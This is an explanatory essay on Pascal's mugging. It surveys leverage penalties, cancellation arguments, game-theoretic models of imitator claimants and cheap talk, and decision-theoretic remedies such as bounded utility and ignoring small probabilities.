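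The title borrows the word for a non-magical person in the Harry Potter books. The target is a physicist, and a few days later a colleague brings in simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. The physicist calculates that, if the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, and that people alive today could prevent this by destroying themselves. Under the rule, no one can have that much leverage, so the physicist must conclude that the equations are wrong. This half of the story is more damaging because the colleague isn't asking for anything, yet a rule meant for strangers in alleys still rejects good physics.

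Even at the scale of the visible universe, ordinary evidence easily overcomes the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming this prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and a person gets far more than that by looking around the room.

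Even with larger numbers, the target need not be as stubborn as the story suggests. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if the mugger is lying. The target's credence rises from 1/X to 10⁹/X, and multiplying by X gives an expected value of a billion lives. The target hands over the five dollars while remaining all but certain that the mugger is lying. Because X cancels out, the decision depends only on the strength of the evidence. This is close to ideal for a target surrounded by imitators, since very few of the people who can name a large number can also tear open the sky.

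Yudkowsky found this reasoning "a bit suspicious". If the sky did open, he would conclude that his original credence had been a mistake and ask the mugger to explain. His imagined mugger points out that if evidence that strong would persuade him, a consistent reasoner must already give the offer enough credence to make it worth five dollars. Yudkowsky replies that he is not fully consistent and does not mind. A mind with limited computing power cannot work out everything its beliefs imply, so seeing the evidence may reveal a mistake that imagining it does not. This is a sensible reply for a person, but it is hard to write into a program, and Yudkowsky described the problem as still wide open.

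A penalty of exactly 1/s also makes every offer worth one expected life, whatever its size, because the chance of saving X lives is 1/X. A claimant cannot gain by promising more, but can still gain by charging less. In one of Yudkowsky's exchanges, the target thinks five dollars is too much for one expected life and bargains the mugger down to a penny for X/500 lives. The probability is now 500/X, so the target still expects to save one life and pays the penny. An agent that adds up all such possibilities also gets a sum that does not converge, since each contributes one life. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the usual penalty on complicated hypotheses, which makes the later terms shrink.

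People usually call this extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken the "dogmatic" response, according to *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post defends it as the most promising way to justify refusing, but grants that an agent whose credence decays with the stakes may still take some long shots. The name seems unfair to Hanson, who gave a reason for the decay, but fits better when the target picks a rate of decay to block the mugging.

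### Would a magician need a wallet?

Bostrom's mugger argues that his word must count at least a little in favour of what he says. Hiller and Hasan think it counts against him. In their dialogue a stranger points out that someone with vast powers would have little use for Pascal's wallet. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the mugger has such powers change by this factor when he asks for it:

P(asks for the wallet | powers) / P(asks for the wallet | no powers)

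Suppose that one ordinary person in a thousand would make this request of Pascal, but only one magician in a million would. Hearing the request then weakens the mugger's case, because it divides the odds of magic by 1,000 and lowers a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁸.

This is a good reason to distrust the mugger, but it does not solve the problem of size. A factor of 1,000 applies equally to every promise, so the mugger can offset it by adding three zeros. To supply the missing factor of 1/s, the mugger's need for a wallet would have to keep falling as the claimed powers grew. It probably falls at first, since a person who can produce 20,000 livres has less need of 10 than a pauper has. But a being that can grant 10¹⁸ days of happiness seems as unlikely to be short of cash as one that can grant 10²¹.

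The claimant can also invent a motive. Bostrom's mugger describes the deal as foreign trade, saying that Pascal's currency is worth a lot in the Seventh Dimension. The mugger in *Pascal's Muggle* claims to want a video of the encounter to make a point at a conference on decision theory. Each story makes the hypothesis more complicated and so less likely, but the claimant could attach the same story to a promise of any size.

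### A crowd of silent promisers

Most of Hiller and Hasan's article concerns a Pascal who does let his credence fall as 1/s, by the formula 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), and who expects the mugger to promise x days with probability 1/2ˣ. After the mugger says his Boss has assured him that 2ˣ others are silently promising the same, Pascal switches to a steeper formula, 1/(10⁶ × (2ˣ + 1,000)). At each stage he adds up the expected days over every promise the mugger might make. Two of the printed totals are wrong, though neither mistake affects the argument:

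| What Pascal adds up | Contribution of a promise of n days | Printed total | Recomputed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mugger alone | n / (2ⁿ × 10⁶ × (n + 1,000)) | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The mugger's offer with 2ⁿ promisers | n / (10⁶ × (n + 1,000)) | no limit | no limit |
| The same, with the steeper formula | n / (10⁶ × (2ⁿ + 1,000)), divided by 10¹⁶ | 1 × 10⁻²⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The mugger's own offer is worth about two billionths of a day of bliss, or less than a fifth of a millisecond. With the silent promisers, each possible promise adds close to a millionth of a day once n is large. The running total passes one day, the value of the wallet in Bostrom's dialogue, after about 1,007,000 terms. Pascal's discount of 10¹⁸ for the craziness of the story only delays this until roughly the 10²⁴th term. The division by 10¹⁶ in the last row is a similar discount.

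The mugger does not need an infinite sum. If he names a figure, 2ˣ people promising x days each are worth more than the wallet once x reaches 26. With the discount, 84 days is enough.

These results depend on treating each promiser as an extra chance. The mugger says the others are presumably no less likely to deliver than he is, and Pascal does not challenge this. Extra promisers do add chances if each has a separate means of delivering, as lottery tickets with different numbers do, but imitators are like photocopies of one ticket. As more imitators join the queue, the number of truthful claimants stays fixed, so the credence in each claimant falls and the total stays the same. If Pascal treated the silent promisers this way, the sum would return to two billionths of a day.

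Laplace gives an example in which one number is drawn from an urn of 100. One witness tells the truth nine times in ten and another seven times in ten, and both announce that the number was 2. If they did not confer, the chance that they are right is 2,079/2,080, because two independent liars would rarely choose the same wrong number. If the less reliable witness just repeats what the other says, the second announcement adds nothing and the chance is still 9/10. Agreement is good evidence only when liars would find it hard to agree, and people who copy an offer agree easily.

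The mugger might answer that his colleagues are not copyists, since the Boss has organised them and they will all deliver if she does. But then they are making a single offer. An organisation that promises 30 days 2³⁰ times is promising about 32 billion days, and Pascal should apply his formula to the total. His credence in 32 billion days is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the whole offer is worth less than a millionth of a day. The sum over all possible promises also stays below a millionth of a day. The Boss gets around the formula by splitting a huge promise into small ones, so that Pascal gives each one the credence he had reserved for small promises.

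On this view, Pascal's steeper formula is less arbitrary than the mugger claims. It replaces x with 2ˣ in the denominator, which is close to what the original formula gives when he applies it to everything on offer. Pascal still lacks an independent reason for choosing a reciprocal. Hanson's count would have given him one if the mugger had offered the days to other people.

### Rewards for refusing

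When Pascal has run out of formulas, the stranger brings in the rival who might reward him for keeping his wallet. Hiller and Hasan model this argument, which they call the "many muggers" response, on an old objection to Pascal's wager: a god who rewards belief may be no likelier than one who rewards disbelief. Let a be the probability of a vast reward if Pascal pays and b the probability if he refuses. Paying is worthwhile only if

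(a − b) × s > d

If a equals b, the left-hand side is zero for every s, and the size of the promise no longer matters.

Pascal first tries to show that a equals b by giving every scenario that breaks the laws of nature the same minimum credence. The mugger objects that some of these scenarios are combinations of others and so must be less likely, and the stranger agrees. The stranger instead pairs each remote outcome of paying with an outcome of refusing that has the same probability and value, so that Pascal can cancel both. For example, if Pascal hands over the wallet, it might grow wings in the mugger's house and land in the mugger's sink. If he keeps it, it might do the same at home.

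On this account, the mugger directs Pascal's attention by describing one remote possibility vividly and leaving out its counterpart. Pascal can ignore the possibility because the counterpart cancels it; improbability alone is not enough. Driving a car has a tiny chance of making the climate worse and an even smaller chance of making it better, so a driver should count the possible harm. The mugger then asks about the danger that he will knock Pascal out. If the next few seconds are divided finely enough, say into quadrillionths, the chance of a blow in any one slice can be as small as one likes. The stranger replies that stepping away makes the blow less likely in every slice, so nothing cancels, and Pascal quickly steps back.

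*Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a practical test based on the same idea: one should ignore reasoning that supports two incompatible acts equally well. In one example, a prophet whose last hundred predictions came true foresees the destruction of her country. The inhabitants can prevent it only by all stamping the correct foot at the same moment, and stamping the wrong one may destroy the country at once. A politician starts a movement to stamp the left foot. Nothing anyone knows favours left over right, so the movement is as likely to doom the country as to save it. Asking the prophet which foot is correct would still be worthwhile.

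The feet are an easy case because the prophet has not said which one to use, whereas the mugger has told Pascal exactly what to do.

### Small differences and large stakes

Yudkowsky had already considered cancellation in his 2007 post and rejected it for finite stakes. With infinite rewards, he thought, it is easy to argue that opposing gods cancel, because the infinities are all the same size. With finite rewards, an AI that actually computed the probabilities would find tiny differences between them, and those differences would decide what it did. *Pascal's Muggle* adds that even if the target began with equal credences that the mugger would save a vast number of people and that he would kill them, the mugger would be at least slightly more likely to say "save" in one case than in the other.

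On Bostrom's figures, if a and b are both near 10⁻¹⁶ and the reward is 10¹⁸ happy days, a 1% difference in favor of paying is worth one happy day, which is the value of the wallet. Pascal can therefore refuse only if he thinks a and b match to within 1%. For a reward of a googolplex days, they would have to match to roughly a googol decimal places.

A commenter on *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* gave a reason to expect paying to come out ahead of refusing. Some philosophers hold that a person's saying something is always some reason to believe it. Even if these philosophers are almost certainly wrong, the target should not be completely sure of that, so it should slightly favour the mugger who has spoken over an anti-mugger it has imagined. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, however, argued that the mugger's speech also draws attention to other strange possibilities,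 such as his being an evil tempter, and saw no reason to think it favoured any one of them enough to matter.

Hiller and Hasan give two replies that do not fit together well. The stranger allows that one set of outcomes may objectively be more likely, but says that Pascal, from his perspective, has no reason to value either set more highly. That fairly describes a person with no usable estimates, but not an agent that has computed a and b and found that they differ.

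The other reply is that asking for a wallet is evidence against having powers. If this gives b a lead of 1%, a tiny difference again decides the matter, this time for refusing. When the mugger promises 10²³ days, refusing is worth 100,000 more happy days than paying, which is over three human lifetimes. By this reasoning, if the mugger has a gun, Pascal should let himself be shot rather than hand over the wallet. Nobody who refuses a mugger wants to refuse for that reason.

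Cancellation becomes safe if a and b are small enough. When each is below c/s, for some constant c, the gap between them multiplied by s is below c, however badly they match. In 2013 Yudkowsky similarly saw no way to stop leftover differences from dominating except a credence of about 1/s or less. So the symmetry argument depends on the penalty it was supposed to replace, and adds little once that penalty is in place. If c is a millionth of a day, as in Pascal's first formula, even a complete mismatch between a and b would be worth less than a tenth of a second of happiness.

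## What does game theory predict when offers are free to make?

How likely a target thinks an offer is to be genuine depends on how many imitators it expects, and the number of imitators depends on how often the target pays. Game theory studies choices that depend on one another in this way. Its simplest prediction is that a target who is certain that claimants care only about their own gain should refuse every unverified offer, however large. The mugger exploits any doubt about claimants' motives.

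### Solving the offer backwards

Treat a single encounter as a game with two moves. The target pays the price or refuses. If it pays, the claimant either delivers the reward or leaves with the money. For a price of 5 and a promised reward of 1,000, the results are as follows, where c is the claimant's cost of delivering:

| What happens | Target gains | Claimant gains |
|---|---|---|
| Target refuses | 0 | 0 |
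| Target pays, claimant leaves | −5 | 5 |
| Target pays, claimant delivers | 995 | 5 − c |

Game theorists solve this kind of game by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and using the answer to work out the move before it. A claimant who already has the money gains 5 by leaving and 5 − c by delivering, where c is the cost of delivery, so the claimant leaves if c is greater than zero. The target can foresee that it would lose 5 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it refuses.

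The promised 1,000 doesn't affect the target's decision, because it changes only the last row of the table, which neither side expects to reach. The target would refuse 10¹⁸ for the same reason. Some people who discuss the mugging online find this decisive. They compare the mugger to an e-mail swindler who promises a prince's fortune in exchange for a small advance, whose e-mail people can delete without knowing the size of the fortune.

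This account fits ordinary fraud well, but it is weakest for magicians, the only claimants who could keep the promise. A being that can create happy days at will may lose nothing by creating them. Then c is zero, the claimant does equally well by leaving or delivering, and backward induction doesn't determine which it will do. Even a slight preference for honesty would then favour delivering.

A more general reply is that the target can't be certain that the claimant is selfish. Some people do what they said they would do even when it costs them something. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, cite a bargaining experiment whose subjects did better than the theoretical maximum for people who lie whenever it pays. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth despite having a reason to lie. Honest people with magic powers are presumably much rarer than honest people, but the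 target needs only a credence above zero. If h is its credence that the claimant is both able and willing to deliver, paying is worth

h × s − d

This is the yielding rule again, and the amount drops out only when h is exactly zero.

Game theorists call a game with this kind of doubt a Bayesian game. Each player may be one of several types, such as honest or selfish, and knows its own type but not the other player's. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (2020) models a hacker and a victim this way. A solution, called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies in which each type does as well as it can, given the other players' strategies.

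### Talk that costs nothing

Farrell and Rabin use "cheap talk" to mean messages that are free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. The mugger's promise is all three. Such talk can still be informative, and they use the example of Sally, who is applying for a job at the Rayco Corporation, to explain when.

Rayco can give Sally a demanding job or an undemanding one. It gains 1 if she is able and gets the demanding job, 3 if she is less able and gets the undemanding job, and nothing if the job doesn't suit her. Rayco thinks she is equally likely to be able or less able. If Sally is happiest in the job that suits her, she tells Rayco how able she is, and Rayco believes her because she has no reason to lie.

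Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will say that she is able in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim. Rayco expects a payoff of 0.5 from giving her the demanding job and 1.5 from giving her the undemanding one, so it gives her the undemanding one. An able Sally misses out on the demanding job because a less able Sally would have made the same claim.

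Claimants are in the same position as this second Sally, since both truthful and false claimants want the target to pay. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general result that if the sender always wants the receiver to take the same one of two actions, no equilibrium is informative. If one wording had a better chance of payment than another, every claimant would use it. Every wording still in use must therefore have the same chance of payment, so a truthful claimant can't improve their chances by choosing among them.

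A promise about one's own future conduct faces a further test. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Susan tells a friend which restaurant she is going to. Farrell and Rabin call her message self-signaling because she wants the friend to believe it only if it is true, and self-committing because being believed gives her a reason to go there, where the friend will be. The mugger's promise is neither, because the mugger wants Pascal to believe it whether or not it is true, and has less reason to come back once Pascal has believed it and paid.

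Some people fall between Susan and the mugger because they want to exaggerate, but only a little. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such people can communicate in rough terms, and that their messages can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, Rayco wants to estimate it correctly, and she would like the estimate to be 0.1 too high. By the formula in Wolitzky's lecture, she can credibly tell Rayco whether her ability is above or below 0.3, but nothing more precise. Rayco will then estimate her ability as 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If her ability is 0.29, she would like Rayco to think it is 0.39. Since 0.15 is slightly closer to 0.39 than 0.65 is, she truthfully reports that she is in the lower range.

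The more Sally wants to exaggerate, the lower the boundary. When she wants an estimate 0.25 too high, the boundary reaches zero and her words convey no information. A claimant who wants the money regardless of the truth has a much stronger incentive to exaggerate, so the claim conveys no information either.

Wolitzky's lecture also contains an apparent exception. A seller who wants to sell one of two goods, and does not care which, can credibly tell the buyer which is better. In the lecture's example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A mugger might likewise be believed about whether the reward would come as money or as happy days. But this describes only the form of the reward, and an imitator with no reward to give can describe it just as easily.

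If talk is uninformative, the target should act on the credence it had before the claimant spoke, which may still mean paying. Rayco would give every applicant the demanding job if it began with an 80% credence that applicants were able, since it would then expect a payoff of 0.8 from the demanding job and 0.6 from the other. For an agent with unbounded utility, paying can have the higher expected utility even at a much smaller credence.

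A commenter in the online discussion *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* thought that "a bunch of cheap and familiar statements" about torturing people in the Matrix should not much change the probability of its happening. The commenter concluded that the mugger hardly matters, because anyone vulnerable to the argument could mug themselves. This seems right about a lone target with a fixed credence. But in a population of claimants who respond to payment, the starting credence depends on who has decided to turn up, so it is a result of the game.

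### Signals that imitators cannot afford

Words alone don't separate honest claimants from imitators, because both can say them equally easily. Spence (1973) argued in *Job Market Signaling* that a useful signal must take less money or effort for people who have the quality the other side is looking for.

In Spence's example, half of the applicants are worth 1 to an employer and the other half are worth 2. The employer can't tell them apart, but it can see how much education each has. Getting y units of education costs a less productive applicant y and a more productive applicant y/2, in money and effort. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by getting the education, and so prefers the wage of 1. A more productive applicant would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and so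 gets the education. The employer's belief that education indicates productivity is therefore correct, even though education doesn't improve anyone's work in the example. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would also separate the groups.

Signals can be wasteful. Without them, the employer would pay everyone the average of 1.5, and both groups would be better off than under the requirement of 1.5 units.

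In the mugging, an imitator who passes as honest collects 5. A test that costs an imitator more than 5 and a truthful claimant less than 5 would therefore keep out imitators who only want the money. The required cost is the same whether they promise 1,000 or 10¹⁸, because they collect 5 either way. Walking up to the target also takes effort, but if it takes everyone the same effort, it fails Spence's condition. Whether claimants could pass a better test, or put up a deposit, depends on what they can prove.

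Spence's employer also stays in the market, sees how well its recruits work, and corrects its beliefs before the next round of hiring. The target cannot make that correction when the claimant promises a reward a thousand years away.

### How many imitators turn up?

Without a signal, the target must rely on the proportion of claimants who are truthful. A simple model of entry predicts that proportion, using standard economic reasoning rather than a published model of the mugging.

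Suppose the promised reward is 1,000, the price is 5, and each approach takes an imitator time and effort worth 1. Ten truthful claimants always make the offer, and the example ignores their own time and effort. The target knows the proportion of truthful claimants but can't tell who they are. Anyone may become an imitator, and people do so as long as it is profitable.

At first there are no imitators. The target pays all ten claimants and gains 995 from each, or 9,950 in total. An imitator who hears of this can spend 1 to collect 5, so imitators begin to arrive, and each one who gets paid takes 5 from the target's total gain. When 1,000 have come, the target is still ahead by 4,950 and still pays everybody. When 1,990 have come, they have used up the whole 9,950. There are now 2,000 claimants, and one in 200 is truthful. The expected reward from paying any of them is

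1/200 × 1,000 = 5

which is exactly the price.

If more imitators came, the target would refuse everyone, each imitator would lose the 1 spent on the approach, and some would give up. If some gave up, the target would go back to paying everyone and the imitators would return. The numbers settle only if the target sometimes pays and sometimes refuses. An imitator breaks even when the probability of payment, q, satisfies

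q × 5 = 1

so q is 0.2. The target is willing to pay one time in five because, at one truthful offer in 200, paying and refusing are equally good. It need not toss a coin for each offer. The model works equally well for a large number of targets of whom a fifth pay.

The accounts for each truthful claimant show what copying has done:

| | No imitators | 199 imitators |
|---|---|---|
| Target's expected gain | 995 | 0 |
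| Imitators' expected gain, after costs | 0 | 0 |
| Truthful claimant's expected payment | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1 |

The target has lost the honest offers' entire value of 999, but the imitators have not gained it. They spent 199 on approaching the target. The other 800 is in rewards that nobody receives, because the target now turns away four out of five truthful claimants.

In general, the target pays with a probability equal to the cost of an approach divided by the price, and the share of offers that are truthful equals the price divided by the promised reward. Cheaper approaches therefore make payment rarer but don't change the target's credence in each offer. If an approach costs 0.001, about what sending a copied message might cost, the target pays one offer in 5,000. If an approach costs nothing, any chance of payment attracts more imitators, so the only stable outcome is that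 the target never pays. This matches the backward induction result without assuming that every claimant is selfish, though it does assume an unlimited supply of imitators.

A target might do better than zero if it could commit in advance to a rate of payment. In the model, it decides only after hearing each offer, like the receiver in a cheap-talk game.

Related models of fraud have similar thresholds. *Phishing for Phools in the Internet of Things* (2017) studies a sender who may be trying to deceive many receivers at once. When a message shows signs of deception, certain receivers ignore it instead of trusting it if the proportion of deceptive senders is above a threshold. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which software agents pose as victims to waste scammers' time. The scammers know what proportion of their targets are fake. As that proportion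 rises, they begin each conversation with more suspicion and abandon it sooner, and above a certain point their earnings turn negative. Both are models, so they are better evidence for the logic of entry and exit than for how real swindlers behave.

### A reward of 10¹⁸

Now keep the price at 5 and raise the promised reward to 10¹⁸, the number of happy days that Bostrom's mugger offers. There are far too few people to discredit such a promise. If all but one of the world's eight billion became imitators, the expected reward from paying any one of them would be

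10¹⁸ / 8,000,000,000 = 125,000,000

The target would pay everyone as long as it had money, and each imitator it paid would make a profit of 4. That profit would attract more imitators if there were anyone left to join them.

If the price is 5 and only one of eight billion claimants is truthful, the imitators can discredit promises of up to 40 billion. More imitators entering no longer protects the target from larger promises.

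Assuming that one real magician exists may be too generous to the mugger. Suppose instead that the target gives a probability of only 10⁻¹⁶ to there being a single truthful magician among the people who make the offer. About 20 imitators are then enough to discredit a promise of 10¹⁸, because the credence in each claimant falls to 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. But if this probability does not depend on the amount promised, a mugger can add twelve zeros to the promise, and the target then needs 20 trillion imitators, or 2,500 offers from every person alive.

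In the model, a target is therefore protected only when there is a limit to what anyone can credibly promise it. If nothing could be worth more than 1,000,000 to the target, a mass-mailing swindle could plausibly attract enough imitators to discredit any promise.

### Few formal models

Very little formal work treats Pascal's mugging as a game in which claimants respond to the target. The nearest work is mostly about Pascal's original wager, and Tarar (2017) reports in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Pascal's Wager* that almost all formal analyses of that wager have treated the human as the only decision-maker. Tarar makes the deity a player too, and finds one equilibrium in which the human wagers that the deity exists and another in which the human does not. Game theory alone does not determine which one occurs. Sober (2018) sketches a model in which a person's belief in God and theological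 commitments change together until they settle at a point that depends on where they began. Neither model covers swindlers who copy an offer because it gets paid.

Tabarrok (2000), in *Believe in Pascal’s Wager?*, comes closer, and predates the mugging's name by seven years. Tabarrok, an economist, offers to put in a good word with God for anyone who accepts the wager, for a fee of all their wealth. Let p₁ be the probability of heaven for someone who pays while Tabarrok's line to God is open, and p₂ the lower probability for someone who does not pay. Multiplying the difference by an infinite reward gives

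(p₁ − p₂) × ∞ = ∞

so the believer should pay, however likely it is that Tabarrok is a charlatan. Competition from other sellers doesn't help. A believer may take the cheaper offers first, but should then accept every remaining offer until the money runs out. Østerdal (2004), in *Pascal’s and Tabarrok’s Wagers*, objected that expected utility theory does not permit this handling of infinities, and then built a different model in which Tabarrok's conclusion holds.

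Imitators can't reduce the expected value of Tabarrok's offer, because any positive credence multiplied by infinity is still infinite. Laplace had argued that a promise deserves less belief the larger it is. Tabarrok accepted this as a way of "avoiding crooks", but asked why credence should fall in just the way Laplace needed. In the entry model, credence in a finite promise falls this way because larger promises can support more profit-seeking imitators, who keep entering until the credence is d/s. Credence therefore falls in proportion to 1/s until no more imitators are left to enter.

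The entry model's prediction also depends on imitators being able to profit. Tabarrok imagines a reader who objects that anyone selling God's favour must, for that reason, have no access to God. He replies by changing the seller to Mother Teresa, who asks people to give up their present lives and serve the poor of Calcutta, and who cannot be accused of wanting the money. Imitators have nothing to collect from an offer like this, so the model predicts that none will make it, and a target who doubts the offer needs a reason other than the threat of imitators.

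## Can the agent protect itself by weighing chances and stakes differently?

An agent that cannot get its credence in an offer low enough to refuse it can change how it uses that credence, for example by capping how much any reward counts or ignoring chances below a certain size. Claimants will adapt once they learn the new rule, so the test of each remedy is how often a claimant who knows the rule can still collect.

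### A ceiling on value

Bounded utility puts a limit on how good any outcome can be. Let M be the most that a reward could add to the target's utility. A claimant gains nothing by promising more than M, so the target pays only if

p × M > d

where p is its credence in a reward worth M. Bostrom's Pascal had a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and a wallet worth one happy day. He would keep the wallet under any ceiling below 10¹⁶ days, or about 27 trillion years. The mugger could ask for something smaller than a wallet, but not for much. With a ceiling of a trillion days, the highest price he could charge is p × M, a ten-thousandth of a day, or about nine seconds of happiness.

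The ceiling works less well against ordinary swindlers. If M is 1,000,000 and the price is 5, the target keeps paying until its credence falls to 1 in 200,000, and imitators profit until then. After that, at the entry model's costs, a claimant who knows the rule can expect to collect a fifth of the time.

A ceiling on utility would be useful even in a world without muggers, because it fixes the failure to converge that de Blanc found. His 2009 paper mentions other solutions, such as considering fewer hypotheses or caring about something besides one's own perceptions. An uncomputable utility function can also work. Suppose utility equals the length of the shortest program that generates what the agent perceives. Each extra unit of utility then requires another bit of program, which halves the probability, so the sum stays finite. But de Blanc thought a bounded function might be the simplest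 solution. Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a thesis on cases like the mugging, that the standard axioms behind expected utility theory imply bounded utility.

A ceiling protects the target only from promises. A claimant can switch to threats, so the target also needs a floor on how bad an outcome can be. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2023) are especially sceptical of a floor, because an extra year of a bad life does not seem less bad when there are already many such years.

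They also describe what a ceiling costs. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring someone very close to the limit, and a coin toss decides between these outcomes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Option B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

A person with this ceiling chooses A, giving up an even chance of 10⁷⁰ times as much life to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery. The same limits apply to disasters. If an asteroid has a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. A target that treats no disaster as worse than a million deaths would calculate an expected loss of only one life.

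The ceiling can also make the value of helping people depend on events far away. If life in remote galaxies has gone well enough to bring the world close to the ceiling, ending poverty on Earth adds almost nothing. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, people live in a utopia with a happy history, but their historians cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the official history is true, a modest benefit to everyone hardly matters, because the world is already near the ceiling. A benefit that reaches only a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real, may look better. A claimant can exploit this, because the target will give extra weight to help that matters only if an unlikely story is true.

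### Ignoring small chances

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested this in 1714 for the St. Petersburg game. The difficulty is choosing the threshold. Kosonen reports that the French naturalist Buffon set it at 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet set it at 1 in 144,768. Monton sets it at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks each person may choose their own.

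A target using Buffon's threshold would ignore the asteroid. Monton's threshold is low enough to avoid that, and it still excludes the promise made by Bostrom's mugger, which had a credence of 10⁻¹⁶. But it doesn't exclude the stranger's story about the plague and the pint in Balfour's pub, which had a credence of 10⁻¹⁵, twice Monton's threshold.

If utility is unbounded, a claimant whose story is probable enough to pass the agent's threshold can still win by promising a large enough payoff. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, an agent with a threshold of 0.00001 would give up any guaranteed good for a 0.000011 chance of something sufficiently better. Claimants who know the threshold will therefore try to make their stories slightly more believable.

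Imitators can spoil this for one another. Suppose three strangers tell the plague story, and the target thinks at most one of them is right but cannot tell which. A credence of 10⁻¹⁵ divided among three is below Monton's threshold, so the target ignores them all. A claimant with a new story that is just believable enough to pass the threshold can collect every time until a few people copy it, and then needs another story.

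The effect of a threshold also depends on how the target divides up the possibilities. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that picks a whole number at random from −1 up to some very large N and pays that many dollars. The game is clearly worth playing, but every result is so unlikely that a target with a threshold would ignore them all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities seriously undermines rational decision-making, partly because what gets ignored depends on how one describes the world.

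The plague story shows how a claimant could take advantage by presenting several outcomes as one. If Balfour's Pascal counts "the pint prevents the plague" as a single outcome, he includes it and values the pint at a tenth of a life. He could instead separate the 1% of those cases in which humanity then lasts its full billion years. Their probability is only 10⁻¹⁷, which is below the line, so he would ignore them. That leaves the cases in which humanity survives the plague but dies out later. If a billion more people live in the meantime, the pint is worth a millionth of a life, or about half an hour.

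Beckstead and Thomas offer a repair called tail discounting. The target ranks the outcomes from worst to best, then ignores only the extreme ends of the list, where the combined probability is below the threshold, except to break ties. In Pruss's game this removes a few of the highest and lowest prizes and leaves the rest. But the value still jumps at the threshold, and someone can make money from the jump.

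### Selling the last sliver of probability

Kosonen shows how. Suppose the target's threshold is 1 in 10,000, and it ignores only chances below that. It holds a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of turning into a 1-in-10,000 chance of a vast prize and otherwise becomes worthless. The overall chance of the prize is 0.0000999, just under the threshold, so the target thinks the ticket is worth nothing.

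A trader now offers, for a fee, to exchange the target's ticket for a definite 1-in-10,000 chance. The target accepts because its rule counts the new ticket but ignores the old one. Yet the old ticket had a 99.9% chance of turning into the new one anyway, and whenever it would have, the trader collects the fee without giving anything up. The trader could set that 99.9% as close to 100% as they like, and the target would still pay the same fee.

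The target has a very small chance of gaining from the exchange, so this is not strictly a money pump, but Kosonen calls it arbitrarily close to pure exploitation. It doesn't help to ignore chances exactly at the threshold too, because the trader can make the same sale just above it.

Two swindlers could adapt the scheme to a mugging. One tells the target a story that falls just short of the threshold, and the other then sells the target corroborating evidence that raises the story above it.

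Kosonen considers a different money pump more serious. It exploits violations of the axiom of Independence, which requires that if X is better than Y, a half chance of X is better than a half chance of Y when the alternative outcome is the same. A target that ignores chances below a threshold can violate this axiom. Suppose X offers a vast prize with a probability just above the threshold, and Y is a small certain gain. The target prefers X, but halving the probability of the prize takes it below the threshold, so the target then prefers the half chance of Y. Kosonen examines several ways for such a target to avoid exploitation, finds none plausible, and concludes that this greatly weakens the case for ignoring small chances.

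### Changing odds that are already substantial

So far the claimant has offered a small chance of a reward that the target would otherwise have no chance of getting. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that in most real choices the good outcome is already possible without the agent's help. For example, a voter's candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning, and one more vote raises that chance slightly.

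Suppose the target has a 49.9999% chance of a prize worth 1,000,000. It can either accept a certain gain of 1 or raise that chance to 50.0001%. The increase is two in a million, which is worth 2 in expectation. No outcome has a small probability, so a target that uses tail discounting takes the gamble. A target with bounded utility also takes it if the ceiling is high enough. A rule is fanatical if it favours giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a much greater one. Tarsney argues that neither tail discounting nor bounded utility is necessarily less fanatical than expected value maximisation about changes like this.

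The stranger in the pub can use this. Pascal already thinks humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting another billion years, and buying the pint would raise that chance by 10⁻¹⁷. Because the chance of survival is far above Monton's threshold, Pascal counts the increase in full under tail discounting and buys the drink. Even with value capped at a trillion lives, the pint would be worth about five hours of one person's life.

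A claimant who knows that the target ignores small probabilities should offer slightly better odds of something the target already considers possible, rather than promise something very improbable.

### Permission to refuse

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) proposes a weaker rule based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. The target must reject any dominated option but may choose freely among the rest.

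When the choice is considered alone, neither paying the mugger nor refusing dominates the other, because paying gives a better chance of a vast reward and refusing gives a better chance of ending up with at least the value of a wallet. The target may therefore refuse. But the same reasoning would also let it refuse a coin toss that wins 1,000 or loses 1, which seems too permissive.

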